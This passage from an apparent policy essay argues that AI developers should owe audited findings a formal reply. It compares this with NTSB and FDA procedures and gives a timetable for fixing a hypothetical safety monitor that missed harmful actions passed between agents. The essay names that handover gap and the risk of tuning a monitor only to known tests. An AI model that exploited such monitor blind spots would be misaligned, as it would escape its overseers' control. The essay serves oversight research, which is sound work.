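METR also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March, and listed the differences between its two reviews (METR, 2026). It promised another review if changes in the updated public version materially affected its opinions. This does not prove that METR's criticism caused the revisions, but readers can see that someone outside the company examined them.

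Auditors can also follow up by repeating a whole assessment. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of four companies in late 2026, and the index in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October. A second round lets METR check whether the weaknesses from the first remain, but the public can track only those that METR tied to a named company. A finding that named no company would not have qualified for the Belfer Center's 211 either, so a developer that obtains anonymity also escapes this kind of public follow-up.

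### How other industries require a reply

The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. One of them, Casper, also co-wrote the GovAI paper on embedded assessments, so the similar advice in the two works is not fully independent.

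Transport has the closest parallel to a non-binding audit finding. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for a refusal. The board then rates the reply as acceptable or unacceptable.

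Regulators in the other industries have stronger powers available. After inspecting a drug factory, the Food and Drug Administration can give the company a written list of problems. The company generally has 15 business days to respond if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding on a warning letter. A nuclear operator cited for a violation normally has to explain the cause, what it has done to correct it, and when it will fully comply. Bank examiners check that a bank has corrected a problem before they close the matter, and American meat plants can't sell their products without the federal inspectors' mark.

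A factory's managers answer quickly because they know what the agency may do next. An AI developer that breaks a voluntary promise to reply risks only bad publicity, so copying the 15-day deadline without the threat of a warning letter would probably produce slower and vaguer answers.

### A timetable for the invented monitor

Suppose the auditor's agreement includes a duty to reply, and the finding is the one about handovers, in which the monitor missed all 30 harmful acts that one agent passed to another. The deadlines below are illustrative, though the 14 days for the written reply matches what the FRONTIER Act would allow. They run from when the engineers have checked the facts.

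| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delivery | The auditor sends the finding to the monitor team and to the executive responsible for safety |
| 2 | Acknowledgement | The executive confirms receipt, names the engineer in charge and states what will limit the danger in the meantime |
| 14 | Written reply | The developer accepts or disputes the finding, sets a date for the repair, and gives reasons for anything it declines to do |
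| 45 | Remedy | The developer connects the second agent's activity to the monitor and shows the auditor the change |
| 60 | Retest | The auditor stages new handovers and repeats some of the earlier tests |
| 75 | Publication | The auditor publishes the finding, the reply and the result of the retest, with any redactions marked |

The temporary measure on day 2 matters most for safety, because the gap stays open for another six weeks. The developer might have a person approve any handover that touches its production systems. This would slow the agents down, giving the developer a reason to finish the repair early.

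The auditor needs to run the retest on handovers the developer hasn't seen, because the engineers could have tuned the monitor to recognise the original 30 and little else. It also needs enough new handovers to put a useful limit on the miss rate. If the monitor missed none of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence, while no misses in 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. Repeating some of the single-agent tests would show whether the repair had damaged what already worked.

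Evaluators already describe retesting as part of their work. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model. Charnock and colleagues add that auditors inside the company can try out a proposed fix under realistic conditions and, if they stay, check that it still works later. A monitor that passes on day 60 could fail in month six, after the developer gives its agents another way to communicate, so the agreement should also require a retest after such changes.

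The auditor should publish on day 75 whatever the developer has done, with a plain status such as "repaired and retested", "repaired according to the developer", "disputed", "declined" or "no reply". OpenAI's patches after the summer pilot would be labelled "repaired according to the developer". Future studies could then distinguish repairs, refusals and silence, which researchers today mostly have to record as a missing response. If the details would still help an attacker on day 75, the auditor could publish only the status.

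A developer that declines to make the repair has still met its duty to reply. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to this kind of default. It argues that evaluators start by assuming AI companies may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public.

A timetable can shift that burden for a single activity. The agreement could say that the temporary measure stays in place until the monitor passes its retest, so a developer that missed every deadline would have to keep a person approving handovers. If the auditor is wrong, the rule would hold up useful agents over a false alarm. It seems excessive for minor findings but reasonable for severe ones, provided the developer can ask for a quick second opinion. It doesn't answer the critics' larger objection, which is about whether companies should be building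 such systems before anyone can show they are safe.

### Whether a duty to reply would keep auditors out

If audits are voluntary, the duty to reply to findings would fall only on companies that agree to be audited, as the legal risks of being audited already do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which control the terms. A company that disliked the deadlines could refuse the next audit or, less visibly, agree to a narrower one.

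How much of this loss would be worth accepting depends on how many findings developers already fix, the very number that private repairs conceal. Suppose they fix only 14% of serious findings, and a duty to reply would raise this to 80%. Auditors could then lose four fifths of their audits and developers would still repair more weaknesses than before. But if developers already fix 85% in private and the duty would raise this to 95%, losing about 11% of audits would cancel the gain. (Both calculations assume that the lost audits would have found as much as the others.)

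A two-page reply is little work for a company that has already hosted an auditor for three weeks. Developers are more likely to fear having to explain a refusal in public, so a private reply to the auditor and the board would probably deter fewer of them. But outsiders would still not know whether the developer had acted.

Developers gain something from repairs too. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it "temporarily slowed model development" because of the Hugging Face incident, and that it faced great cost and research delays. Repairing a weakness beforehand would be much cheaper. That is a good reason to invite auditors and fix what they find, but a developer could do both without accepting any duty to reply.

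A little evidence suggests that public criticism doesn't end cooperation. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access some months after METR published detailed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. But Anthropic had no duty to answer those findings in public, and it had been unusually willing to host auditors from the start. A legal duty on every large developer would remove the advantage of refusing, though it could still lead companies to answer only what an auditor asked.

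To detect whether a duty to reply makes developers less willing to grant access, someone would have to record the audits that didn't happen. Auditors could log each request for access, the terms they proposed, and what the developer granted or refused, including days on site and records. If developers with a duty to reply began to refuse requests or narrow the scope of audits, and other developers did not, the duty would be a plausible cause. A serious incident in the same months could confuse the comparison, since it might make developers either more willing to admit auditors or more guarded.

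Auditors could instead randomly assign each developer a contract offer with or without the duty. With only ten developers, the result would be unclear. If four of five accepted the contract without the duty and two of five accepted the one with it, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in four even if the duty had no effect. Researchers might learn more from contract drafts, especially if a developer agreed to everything else and struck out the deadlines.

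It is easier to test whether the duty leads to more repairs, because a few developers can receive many findings. In each audit, the auditor could randomly give half of the moderate findings a deadline and a public status, follow up the other half in private, and retest all of them after 90 days. With 50 findings in each group, a rise in repairs from 60% to 80% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, if the findings were reasonably independent. All severe findings should get deadlines and be excluded from the trial. The private half would also give researchers a direct estimate of how many moderate weaknesses developers repair without a deadline or public status.
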